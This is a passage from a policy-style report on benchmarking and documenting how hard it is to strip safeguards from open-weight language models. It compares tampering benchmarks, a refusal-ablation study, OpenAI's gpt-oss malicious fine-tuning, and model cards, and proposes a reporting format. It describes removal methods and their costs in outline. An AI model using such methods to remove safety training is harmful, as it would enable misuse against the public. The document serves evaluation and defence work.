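TAR, the defence that trains a model against simulated attackers, came last in TamperTest with a score of 0.145 in the results table, though the paper's text gives 0.161. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability was 0.144.

A safety score of 0.917 means that the model answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%. A model that had forgotten the subject would score close to chance. More likely, the model often failed to give a usable answer, and the software counted those failures as safety on the biology questions and as a lack of capability on the other exams.

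TamperBench offers some support for this. Hossain and colleagues found that the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In 22% of its responses, the TAR model did not give an answer letter as instructed. When another model graded the text of the responses, the TAR model's score rose only to 24%, so the missing letters did not explain most of the loss.

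Both benchmarks show that TAR badly damages the model, but they present its benefit differently. TamperBench reports a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 below that of the undefended model and gives the exam score separately, so readers can decide whether the improvement is worth the damage. TamperTest combines the two into one ranking, in which TAR comes last, so readers can't tell that the defence had any effect on the attack. TamperBench's harmfulness figure can also mislead, because its limit of a tenth applies only to the loss caused by the attack, measured from the defended model's own starting score. The figure doesn't reflect the much larger loss caused by TAR itself.

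The disagreement extends beyond TAR. Six models have figures in both papers that can be compared. The TamperBench column gives average harmfulness over the malicious attacks, as graded by the second judge, so lower is better, while higher is better in the TamperTest column.

| Model | TamperBench, average harmfulness | TamperTest, integral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.41 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.55 | 0.277 |
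| Qwen3 4B | 0.62 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.320 |

TamperBench and TamperTest rank the six models very differently. The rank correlation is about −0.5, with more resistant models ranked higher in both. Six models are too few to estimate the size of that correlation with much confidence, but they are enough to show that "tamper resistance" has no fixed meaning unless the benchmark is named. TamperBench measures whether an attacked model complies and how well it answers, while TamperTest measures whether it knows biology and remains generally capable.

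### Whether newer models resist refusal ablation

Both benchmarks cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and none of TamperBench's nine attacks is refusal ablation. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a study from November, partly fills these gaps by comparing an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models. The models in four of the pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters and come from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma), the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) and the French company Mistral. The fifth pair has smaller Qwen models.

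Young used direction-based and optimisation-based edits. Direction-based editing finds a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies refusal and changes the weights to suppress it. Optimisation-based editing searches more freely for weight changes that make the model process harmful requests like harmless ones. The developer of the optimisation-based method had reported that direction-based edits increasingly fail on new models, but nobody had checked this independently.

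Each method was given 100 search trials on every model. Young discarded edits that changed the model's predictions for the first word of its answers to harmless requests by more than a set limit, then kept the remaining edit that left the fewest refusals on 100 harmful development prompts. Young tested the edited model on 972 other harmful prompts, and WildGuard, a language model trained to moderate conversations, labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

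The table shows how much more often the newer release refused than the older one, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the small pair. The last column gives the lowest refusal rate that any edit achieved on each release.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After optimisation-based edit | Lowest refusal, older and newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
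| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9%, 14.0% |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Small Qwen | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7%, 18.0% |

The change ranged from −1 to +37 points for one class of edit and from −26 to +34 for the other, so removal did not become uniformly harder. Testing only the OLMo pair with direction-based edits would have shown a large gain in resistance, while testing only the Mistral pair would have shown none.

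Testing with a single method can be badly misleading. Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of the prompts before editing and 90.1% after the simplest direction-based edit, but only 0.6% after the optimisation-based edit. Since an attacker can choose the method, the last column of the table better indicates how easily safeguards can be removed than the two columns before it. The differences between models are mostly smaller in that column.

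Some models may also appear resistant because the tool doesn't suit them. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output, which partly undoes a direction-based edit. When Young corrected one method for this, refusal fell by 3 to 20 points on all four of these models. On Gemma-4-31B, where refusal fell most, the correction also lowered average ability by 21 points.

### Four more ways to change the verdict

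Removal tools often count refusals by searching for stock phrases in the answer. Over the 42 models edited in the main runs, this method gave nearly the same average refusal rate as WildGuard when it was applied only to the first 100 tokens, although the two differed by an average of 7 points on individual models, in either direction. When applied to the full answer, phrase matching found 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, mainly because edited models often comply and then add a disclaimer.

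Phrase matching and WildGuard disagreed more after the models were edited. Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the two methods was 0.73 on the original models and 0.39 on the edited ones. WildGuard and a second language-model judge agreed much better, at 0.82, but they could share the same mistakes, and no person checked the labels. In earlier work that Young cites, kappa against human labels was 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models trained as judges.

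Changing the outcome measure reverses one of the conclusions. By WildGuard's refusal labels, one of the four edits worked slightly better on the newer large Qwen model than on the older one. When Young instead counted harmful answers with another classifier, all four edits worked less well on the newer model.

Of the 972 prompts, 772 came from four public test sets and 200 from a collection of malicious-code requests that Young had helped to compile. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on the code requests and 6.8 points lower on the public sets. The combined difference of +4.7 points depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of code requests and public prompts, it would have been about +21. A developer could therefore get a favourable result by changing the mix, and a reader who saw only the total could not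 tell.

A limit of 100 trials and a small permitted change to the model both restrict the attacker, but people who publish stripped models don't have to follow such limits. One public copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit, and a public copy of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. These copies differed more from the original models than Young's edits did, but their average ability was within a point of the originals'. By this measure, the two newer models no longer look harder to strip than their predecessors did in Young's best results, although an equally unrestricted search might also have lowered the older models' refusal rates further.

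The limit on drift is also a poor utility constraint. Across 56 edited models, the change in the first word's predictions had practically no correlation with the loss of ability (−0.03), and the two models that lost the most ability had both stayed within the limit. Drift measured over the whole answer had a stronger correlation (−0.48), but not strong enough to replace testing ability directly.

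Young repeated the whole search for the small Qwen pair with a second random seed. The refusal rate of the edited models changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. After the optimisation-based edit, the newer model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older model's with the first seed, but the same with the second.

Young ran the larger models only once, so how much their results vary between runs is unknown. If they vary as much as the small models' results, a difference for a single method must exceed about 26 points to be distinguishable from chance, and only 5 of the 16 differences in the larger pairs do. Under another plausible assumption, that results vary less when refusal is close to 0 or 100%, only one difference is distinguishable from chance. When Young averaged the direction-based methods within each of the larger pairs, only the OLMo increase was distinguishable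 under both assumptions. Confidence intervals that reflect only the number of prompts would have made nearly all of the differences appear distinguishable from chance.

### Which comparisons are sound

Two scores are comparable if they come from the same version of the same attack suite, with the same search budget, judge, utility constraint, harmfulness test and mix of test prompts. The gap between them must also exceed the variation between repeated runs. By this standard, a TamperBench score is not comparable with a TamperTest score, nor is a refusal rate from Young comparable with one from Kuo and colleagues.

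Within one benchmark, comparing a model with and without a defence is usually more reliable than comparing two model families. The two versions share a design, so an attack tool that suits one probably suits the other, unless the defence works by disrupting the tool. Forty trials on a Llama model and 40 on a Qwen model may not be equally strong attacks, as the Gemma and OLMo results suggest. A family may seem resistant only because the tool suits it poorly. An evaluator who finds an unusually resistant model should therefore try a different class of attack before publishing the score.

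Young proposes that audits of refusal ablation include, at a minimum, both classes of edit, at least two seeds, prompts from more than one source, two automatic judges, more than one limit on how far the model may change, and a direct test of ability. People would also label about 100 answers on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree. Most of this requires few resources. A direct search on one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes on a single GPU for direction-based edits and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based one, so even a small organisation could easily run a second seed.

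When a benchmark's maintainers add a stronger attack, they have to run it on the old models as well to keep the ranking current. Every earlier score becomes too favourable by an unknown amount that differs between models. If the maintainers test only new releases, the ranking will favour the models tested earlier.

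## What developers and evaluators publish now

A developer could run tampering tests on a model before release and report the results in its documentation, alongside the benchmark scores. A few developers now run such tests and publish some account of what the altered model can do, but not what altering it required. Other developers publish nothing on the subject.

### gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning

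OpenAI published the fullest account with gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, five of its researchers tried to make the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could. They removed its refusals and then trained separate versions to excel at biology and at cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

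Reinforcement learning was used to remove the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying. Refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions.

The effect was largest in biology. One test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher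 than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three.

Malicious fine-tuning achieved little in cybersecurity. The released model had never refused these tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Training on 264 hacking challenges improved its results on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints.

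OpenAI used its most effective internal training methods, so the study probably came closer to the worst case than most outsiders could have at the time. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum ability. Their training sets were small and their software tools were simple. An attacker might also gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out.

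The researchers also examined whether the filtering had mattered. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the researchers trained o4-mini not to refuse, the two models did about equally well on biology. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because halving a dataset still leaves a model much to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed nearly everything on their subject.

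The study does not report a cost for removing refusals, although one of its stated questions was how easily someone could apply such methods after the release. It mentions a seven-figure dollar sum, but this is the computing budget of an imagined attacker and covers specialist training as well as the removal of refusals. Treating this sum as the price of removal could overstate it by a factor of hundreds, given that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on the much larger GLM-5.3. Wallace and colleagues note that their evaluation scores leave out factors that might make one model's risk different from another's, including ease of fine-tuning.

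### Inkling and the comparison with existing models

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released the 975-billion-parameter model Inkling in July 2026. The short safety section of its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions tests on "refusal-suppressed variants" meant to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. These tests covered cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The card does not report the variants' scores or the effort needed to make them.

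Thinking Machines Lab's company post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published two weeks later, describes a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the worst-case capabilities of Inkling and a smaller version. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release. One of them, FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues developed the Safety Gap Toolkit, tried to elicit dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

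If that conclusion is right, it hardly matters how easily Inkling's safeguards can be removed, since an attacker could use another model. But a reader of the card can't check the conclusion without the scores of the altered Inkling and of the models it was compared with. The card's refusal scores are no substitute, because they don't measure resistance to tampering. Open and closed models score alike on StrongREJECT, which the card reports so that higher is safer. Inkling scored 98.6%, and the eight other models in the same table scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. Three of the nine are closed models, whose weights users can't alter, but Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored highest.

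The card is much more precise about hardware. Running Inkling takes 16 Nvidia H200 processors, or 8 for a compressed version. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $32 or $16 an hour. Readers can therefore estimate the cost of running a copy without safeguards, but not the cost of removing them.

OpenAI gave similar weight to what other models could already do. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model performed about as well as gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning. They did not fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

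Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can miss a gradual rise to a dangerous level of capability, because each release may be only slightly more capable than the last. If every new model scores 4 points above the best existing one, ten releases add 40 points, yet each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

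Open-weight models are becoming more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent ones matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

### Cards with no removal test

Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) contains nothing on refusals, safety testing or the removal of safeguards. It reports that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

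The card's footnotes show how thoroughly a developer can document a test so that others can reproduce the result. For a benchmark on discovering software flaws, they list the version of the agent software, the sampling settings, the number of tasks (1,507), the number of runs (one) and the websites the model could reach. A report on a safeguard-removal test would need much the same details.

Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to allow for safety work, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the model card has no safety section and gives no results from that work, so anyone who wants to know how hard it is to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards has to rely on Anthropic, a competitor.

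Google's 2024 report on its Gemma models and Meta's on Llama 3 included tests of how often the models refused unsafe prompts, but Wallace and colleagues object that these tests covered only the versions the developers released.

Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published as of 2025. Meta said it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 briefly showed low compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing. The companies may have tested more than they published, and the review predates the 2026 models.

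### What official evaluators measure

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluates open-weight models after their release. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It could have altered the model, but it left the built-in safeguards in place and tested them only with prompts.

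GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). In both biology and cybersecurity, the jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. But the model refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison.

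CAISI calls these results a "lower bound" because they show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone. An attacker who alters the weights can do at least as well. CAISI also states in the executive summary that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards withstand jailbreaks. This warning would apply equally whether removing the safeguards cost $5 or $500,000.

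CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, also assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They first published the results on July 23, 2026, four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the cyber tasks. The assessment does not test removing the safeguards or report what removal would cost.

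CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on September 17. Fasano and colleagues cite its finding that the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on October 30 with an evaluation of the model's ability to develop attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

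In their cyber tests, gpt-oss, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 refused none of the tasks, so an attacker would have had nothing to remove. The removal cost for those tasks is therefore zero, and the ordinary scores already show what a user could get without safeguards. GLM-5.2 did refuse openly malicious requests, however, so its removal cost for those would be different. A removal cost is hard to interpret unless the kind of request is named.

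The table shows what five of these documents contain.

| Document | Removal mentioned | Removal tested | Cost stated | Post-removal capability stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study of gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | No, only an assumed attacker budget | Yes, with scores |
| Inkling model card | Yes | Yes | No | A general conclusion, no scores |
| GLM-5.3 model card | No | No test reported | No | No |
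| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | No | No | No | No |

### What the Safety Gap Toolkit adds

Dombrowski and colleagues designed their toolkit to make the last column easier to fill in. It tests a model as released, removes the safeguards by fine-tuning or refusal ablation, and repeats the tests. The tests measure compliance with dangerous requests, accuracy on the WMDP exam, and the quality of answers to harmless questions. The researchers multiply compliance by accuracy to get what they call effective dangerous capabilities. The safety gap is the increase in this product after the safeguards are removed.

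The toolkit was applied to Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the largest about 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed these scores, but it raised compliance with harmful requests from typically below 5% in the original models to as much as 95%.

Tests of the released version can therefore mislead. If the smallest and largest Llama models each complied with 95% of dangerous requests after their safeguards were removed, their effective dangerous capabilities would be 0.52 and 0.81. For most of the original models, the figure was below 0.05 regardless of size. Someone who saw only the original figures would conclude that larger models were no more dangerous, even though the largest would score more than 50% higher than the smallest without safeguards.

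Removing safeguards by fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models. Refusal ablation left quality almost unchanged. The multiple-choice scores did not clearly reflect the damage from fine-tuning, so the safety gap, which uses only compliance and accuracy, can overstate how useful a fine-tuned model would be to an attacker.

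The study covers two model families with ordinary refusal training, so it does not show how large the gap would be for a model built to resist tampering. When Dombrowski and colleagues published the toolkit, it could remove safeguards only from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight H100 processors. They had to fine-tune a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama separately and could not apply refusal ablation to it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and Inkling has 975 billion, so a developer of either would have needed to extend the toolkit.

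The toolkit does not measure the computing effort needed to remove safeguards, which Dombrowski and colleagues describe as "relatively minimal". Their software already carries out the removal, so recording the GPU-hours would be a small addition.

### Whether capability is enough

OpenAI's study assumes that a determined attacker can remove the refusals, and measures what the attacker could do with the resulting model. There are good reasons not to measure the cost of removal as well. Once one person has published a stripped copy, everyone else can use it without paying for removal. The cost also makes no difference if the stripped model can do little harm, and if the model could help kill many people, raising the cost from $4,000 to $40,000 would hardly justify releasing it.

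Capability scores may also be easier to reproduce than measurements of how hard safeguards are to remove. *GLM-5.3* gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24.4%, and CAISI measured 21.4% with its own version of the test. Retests of tamper-resistant models have often differed from the original results by far more.

But post-removal capability depends on how much the attacker spends, so a single number can't describe it either. Suppose two models both answer 70% of hazardous biology questions correctly after an attack costing a million dollars. After a $100 attack, one reaches 68%, because the attack only had to stop it from refusing. The other reaches 35%, because its developer had filtered the training data and the attacker must teach it the subject. Reporting only the million-dollar attack would make the two look equally risky, although far more people can afford the $100 attack. Evaluators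 therefore need to report the attacker's budget alongside the capability figure, and ideally give results for more than one budget. They also need to disclose their search budget, as they do for a removal cost, because a better attack might produce a more capable model than any they made.

One reason to publish the cost of removal as well is to give companies an incentive to invest in better defences. If documentation contains only the capability reached by a very well-funded attacker, a developer that makes removal ten times as expensive may get no credit for it. A published cost would let customers and regulators see the difference. It would also help readers interpret high refusal scores. A reader who sees an accurate score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT might well think the model is safe in anyone's hands, unless the card also reports that testers removed the refusals for $50.

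Developers may also have an incentive to make their safeguards look stronger than they are. A developer could search less for attacks that need few resources, or tune its defence to the particular attack named in the documentation. There may be little difference to reward at present, since models' worst-case scores on TamperBench are nearly the same. Having outsiders run the test, as Thinking Machines Lab did for other risks, would reduce the conflict of interest. The problem mostly affects high figures, because a developer has no obvious motive to understate the strength of its safeguards.

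Others may object to publishing any removal cost because readers will trust it too much. People tend to copy numbers without their caveats, and a removal cost looks like a specification, although it records only the best attack found by a certain date. The mistake could be serious if a developer used the cost to justify a release. Suppose a company decides that a dangerous model is acceptable to release because its testers needed $500,000 to remove the safeguards. If someone finds a $90 method a month later, the company can correct the model card but can't withdraw the model. A company that never relied on the cost wouldn't need such a correction.

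Documentation that leaves out the cost of removing safeguards can still give false assurance, because it already includes reassuring figures such as refusal rates for the unaltered model. Those rates are probably more misleading than a removal cost would be, since any user with the weights can alter the model. If a removal cost is published, its wording affects whether it remains accurate. "Testers removed the refusals for $50 on this date" stays true whatever anyone discovers later, while "resists attacks costing up to $50" may not.

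Careful wording would not fully solve the problem with reporting high costs, since readers would still find a successful $500,000 removal reassuring. A developer could reasonably use such a figure to compare two defences, but it should decide whether to release the model as if removal were cheap. OpenAI's approach therefore seems right for the release decision. The cost is more useful to people choosing between models that are already public, or to those who want to know whether defences are improving.

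## How other fields report resistance to attack, and a worked documentation entry

Buyers can already look up how well a safe, smartcard or encryption program resists attack. Safes are rated in minutes, smartcards in points and encryption in bits. None of these schemes fits a model that anyone can copy, but each has dealt with a problem that would also affect a published rating of how hard a model's safeguards are to remove.

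### Minutes of work on a safe

The usual American ratings for safes come from UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), a standard better known as UL 687. Each class specifies the tools used, the length of the attack and the part of the safe attacked. A TL-15 safe must withstand 15 minutes of work with tools that, according to the retailer Dean Safe, include carbide drills, cutting wheels and power saws. A TL-30 safe must withstand 30 minutes. For both classes, testers attack only the door and front face. The letters TRTL mean they also use torches, TXTL adds explosives, and X6 means they attack the body as well. A UL bulletin (2009) lists classes up to TXTL-60X6.

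The minutes are "net working time", which the retailer Safe and Vault Store describes as the time a tool is touching the safe. If a drill bit breaks, the clock stops while the testers replace it. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*.

A model card could copy most of UL's rating format for safes, which specifies what the attackers had to work with, what counted as getting in and which sides they tried. A TL-30 rating gives no information about the sides that weren't tested, and a card that covers only fine-tuning attacks likewise gives none about other kinds of attack. SEAM, for example, was built to withstand harmful fine-tuning, but refusal ablation defeated it on most test requests. Net working time, like the GPU-hours of a single successful run, leaves out preparation and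 failed attempts. This omission does little harm with safes because UL applies the same rule to all of them.

The minutes in a safe's rating transfer poorly to open-weight models. A TL-15 rating means that an attack failed for 15 minutes, which is useful because a burglar has to leave before somebody comes, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model. A burglar must start again on each new safe, whereas a model whose safeguards have been removed can be copied for everyone who wants it. Safe-breaking tools also seem to change more slowly than attacks on models. The 2011 edition of UL 687 is still current, and UL reaffirmed it by 2020, while the current version of the TamperBench paper uses stronger attacks than the first.

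### Points for what the attacker needs

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Its evaluators score an attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires, and a higher total means a more resistant product. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) lists much the same factors for certification in the European Union. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, compares the general method with the version for smartcards, which scores finding an attack separately from repeating it.

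| Factor | General method | Smartcards, finding the attack | Smartcards, repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 to 19 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 10 |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

The general method awards up to 10 more points for access. An open-weight model can earn none of them, because the attacker can keep a copy forever. It also earns few of the 11 points for knowledge, unless the developer keeps the design of a defence secret. So up to 21 of the 48 points available for these four factors are unavailable before anyone tests the safeguards. A model card should record the remaining factors, which are time, expertise and equipment. Published removal prices usually leave out expertise.

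The smartcard scheme's two phases correspond closely to the effort required of the first person to remove a safeguard and the effort required of later users. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) requires evaluators to score the phases separately, and mentions the case where someone has published a script online. It then adds the two scores together, which would be a mistake for models.

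Two invented attacks show why, using only the three factors in the table. A team of experts with secret design documents needs more than four months to find the first attack, but any layman can then repeat it within a day. It scores 6 + 7 + 9 for finding and 3 + 0 + 0 for repeating, or 25 in total. Any layman can find the second attack within a day, but carrying it out takes the same kind of team more than four months on every card. It scores 1 + 0 + 0 and 10 + 6 + 5, or 22. The first attack gets the higher total, so it counts as harder, although it is far more dangerous once someone publishes it. Removing a model's safeguards is nearly always like the first attack, so a model card should report the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it.

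GlobalPlatform also notes that smartcards are often impossible to update, while manufacturers often patch connected devices regularly. It calls the scaling of attacks on connected devices "catastrophic". An open-weight model has both disadvantages, because released copies cannot be updated and attacks on them scale.

### Bits with an expiry date

In its guidance SP 800-57, the US standards agency NIST measures the strength of encryption in bits. A strength of *n* bits means that the best known attack takes about $2^n$ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. To break RSA, a widely used form of encryption, an attacker has to split a very large number into its two prime factors. The number's strength is much lower than its length in bits. A 1,024-bit RSA number provides 80 bits of strength and a 2,048-bit number provides 112, according to the table reproduced in the blog post *NIST Security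 Strength Time Frames* (2012).

NIST attaches dates to these levels. In that table, 80 bits was acceptable through 2010, deprecated through 2013 and disallowed for new protection from 2014. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) reproduces the current revision, in which 112 bits is acceptable through 2030 and disallowed for new protection after that. A separate rule, "legacy use", covers reading data encrypted earlier.

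NIST sets these dates as a matter of policy and can change them. According to NIST text reproduced by the energy-industry body NAESB, the agency now intends to deprecate 112-bit digital signatures after 2030 and disallow them only after 2035, because organizations will be moving to quantum-resistant methods in those years. Encryption Consulting, a security company, reports that this plan was still a draft in mid-2026.

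The record for factoring RSA numbers shows how suddenly a reported figure can become outdated. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when the record rose to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896. Weis (*RSA-896*, 2026) factored the 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is about 263,000 GPU-hours, or $526,000 at $2 an hour, and about 120 times the computing Anthropic needed to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit RSA cheaper, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

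A security manual printed in August 2026 could have correctly stated that the RSA factoring record was 829 bits, and it would have been out of date within weeks. NIST's guidance needed no correction, because NIST had stopped accepting 1,024-bit RSA for new protection 12 years earlier and nobody has publicly factored a number of that size yet. NIST set an expiry date before any successful attack, and developers could do the same for the removal costs they report.

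Cryptography's bits of security don't transfer to model safeguards. Cryptographers can estimate how much computation an attack on a longer key would take because they have a well-studied algorithm whose running time grows in a known way. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes this year's records to faster engineering, with no new mathematics, and extrapolates that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. No comparable formula exists for a model's safeguards. Cryptographers can also add strength easily. Moving from 1,024-bit to 2,048-bit RSA adds 32 bits of strength, a factor of more than four billion. By comparison, removing safeguards cost $2.50 for Llama 3 70B and $4,400 for GLM-5.3, a difference of only about 11 bits.

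A developer also cannot replace released weights as a company replaces an old key, because the weights are more like an encrypted file that somebody has already copied. The file's owner can choose a stronger key for the next file, but the copy keeps its old protection.

### What standards for AI evaluations cover

Ratings for safes and encryption strengths are short because the standards behind them fix most of the conditions. No such standard exists for removing safeguards, so the documentation has to describe the test. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for what model reports should include about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partially satisfies. A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio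 benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares three reports from spring 2025 with these criteria.

Several of the criteria also apply to removal tests. A report should identify the exact model version and the safeguards that were active during testing. It should give the number of test questions and, if the testers used only part of a test, explain how they chose the questions. If a model graded the answers, the report should name it and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other graders. The report should also include the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before or after seeing the results.

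The information must appear in the model report itself, so a human baseline given only in the benchmark's original paper earns no credit. This rule suits open-weight models because someone choosing between two of them is unlikely to search an appendix for the utility constraint.

STREAM also covers details that would help attackers. A developer can leave these out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then confirms in the report that it has received them. Someone reporting a removal test could likewise name the general kind of attack in public and give the settings to the institute.

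None of the 28 criteria in STREAM's checklist covers what an attack cost. However, one of its sample texts does give an attacker's budget, describing a small group of novices with about $15,000 who want to make a biological weapon. If it had the skill, such a group could pay the $4,400 computing bill for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards and have about 70% of its money left. Readers can't make this comparison if a report describes the attacker only as "well resourced".

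McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard grades reporting, not model safety. A report on a dangerous model could earn every point. Likewise, a documentation entry on safeguard removal could be complete even if the model it describes is dangerous.

### The entry, field by field

An entry with 13 fields would cover what the retests and benchmarks have shown to matter. The first field, *safeguard tested*, gives the exact model version, whether the safeguard is refusal or missing knowledge, and the kind of request. Model size also matters. In a preliminary test by Hossain and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The *attack suite and version* should cover at least one attack that involves training and one that does not, just as an X6 rating covers the whole safe. The *date*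 should be that of the test runs, since a report may appear months later.

The next two fields define success. The *harmfulness threshold* should include the test, the judge and the score that counts as a removal. The *utility constraint* should include the exam and the largest permitted loss. If the model has an added defence, the developer should also report how much the defence itself reduced the model's ability, since TAR reduced it a great deal. Developers should fix both fields before testing. Ideally, they would all use the same two or three harmfulness thresholds, so that none could pick the one that makes its own model look best.

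Four fields describe the effort. The *search budget* covers every configuration and random seed, including those that failed, and any rescaled copies of the model. *Examples* covers the number of training examples, their source and what they cost to obtain. *GPU type and hours* should give two totals, for the whole search and for the best run. *Labour* should give hours and skill level, following Common Criteria. "Forty hours by an engineer who had removed safeguards before" is much more useful than a wage bill, which depends on where the engineer lives.

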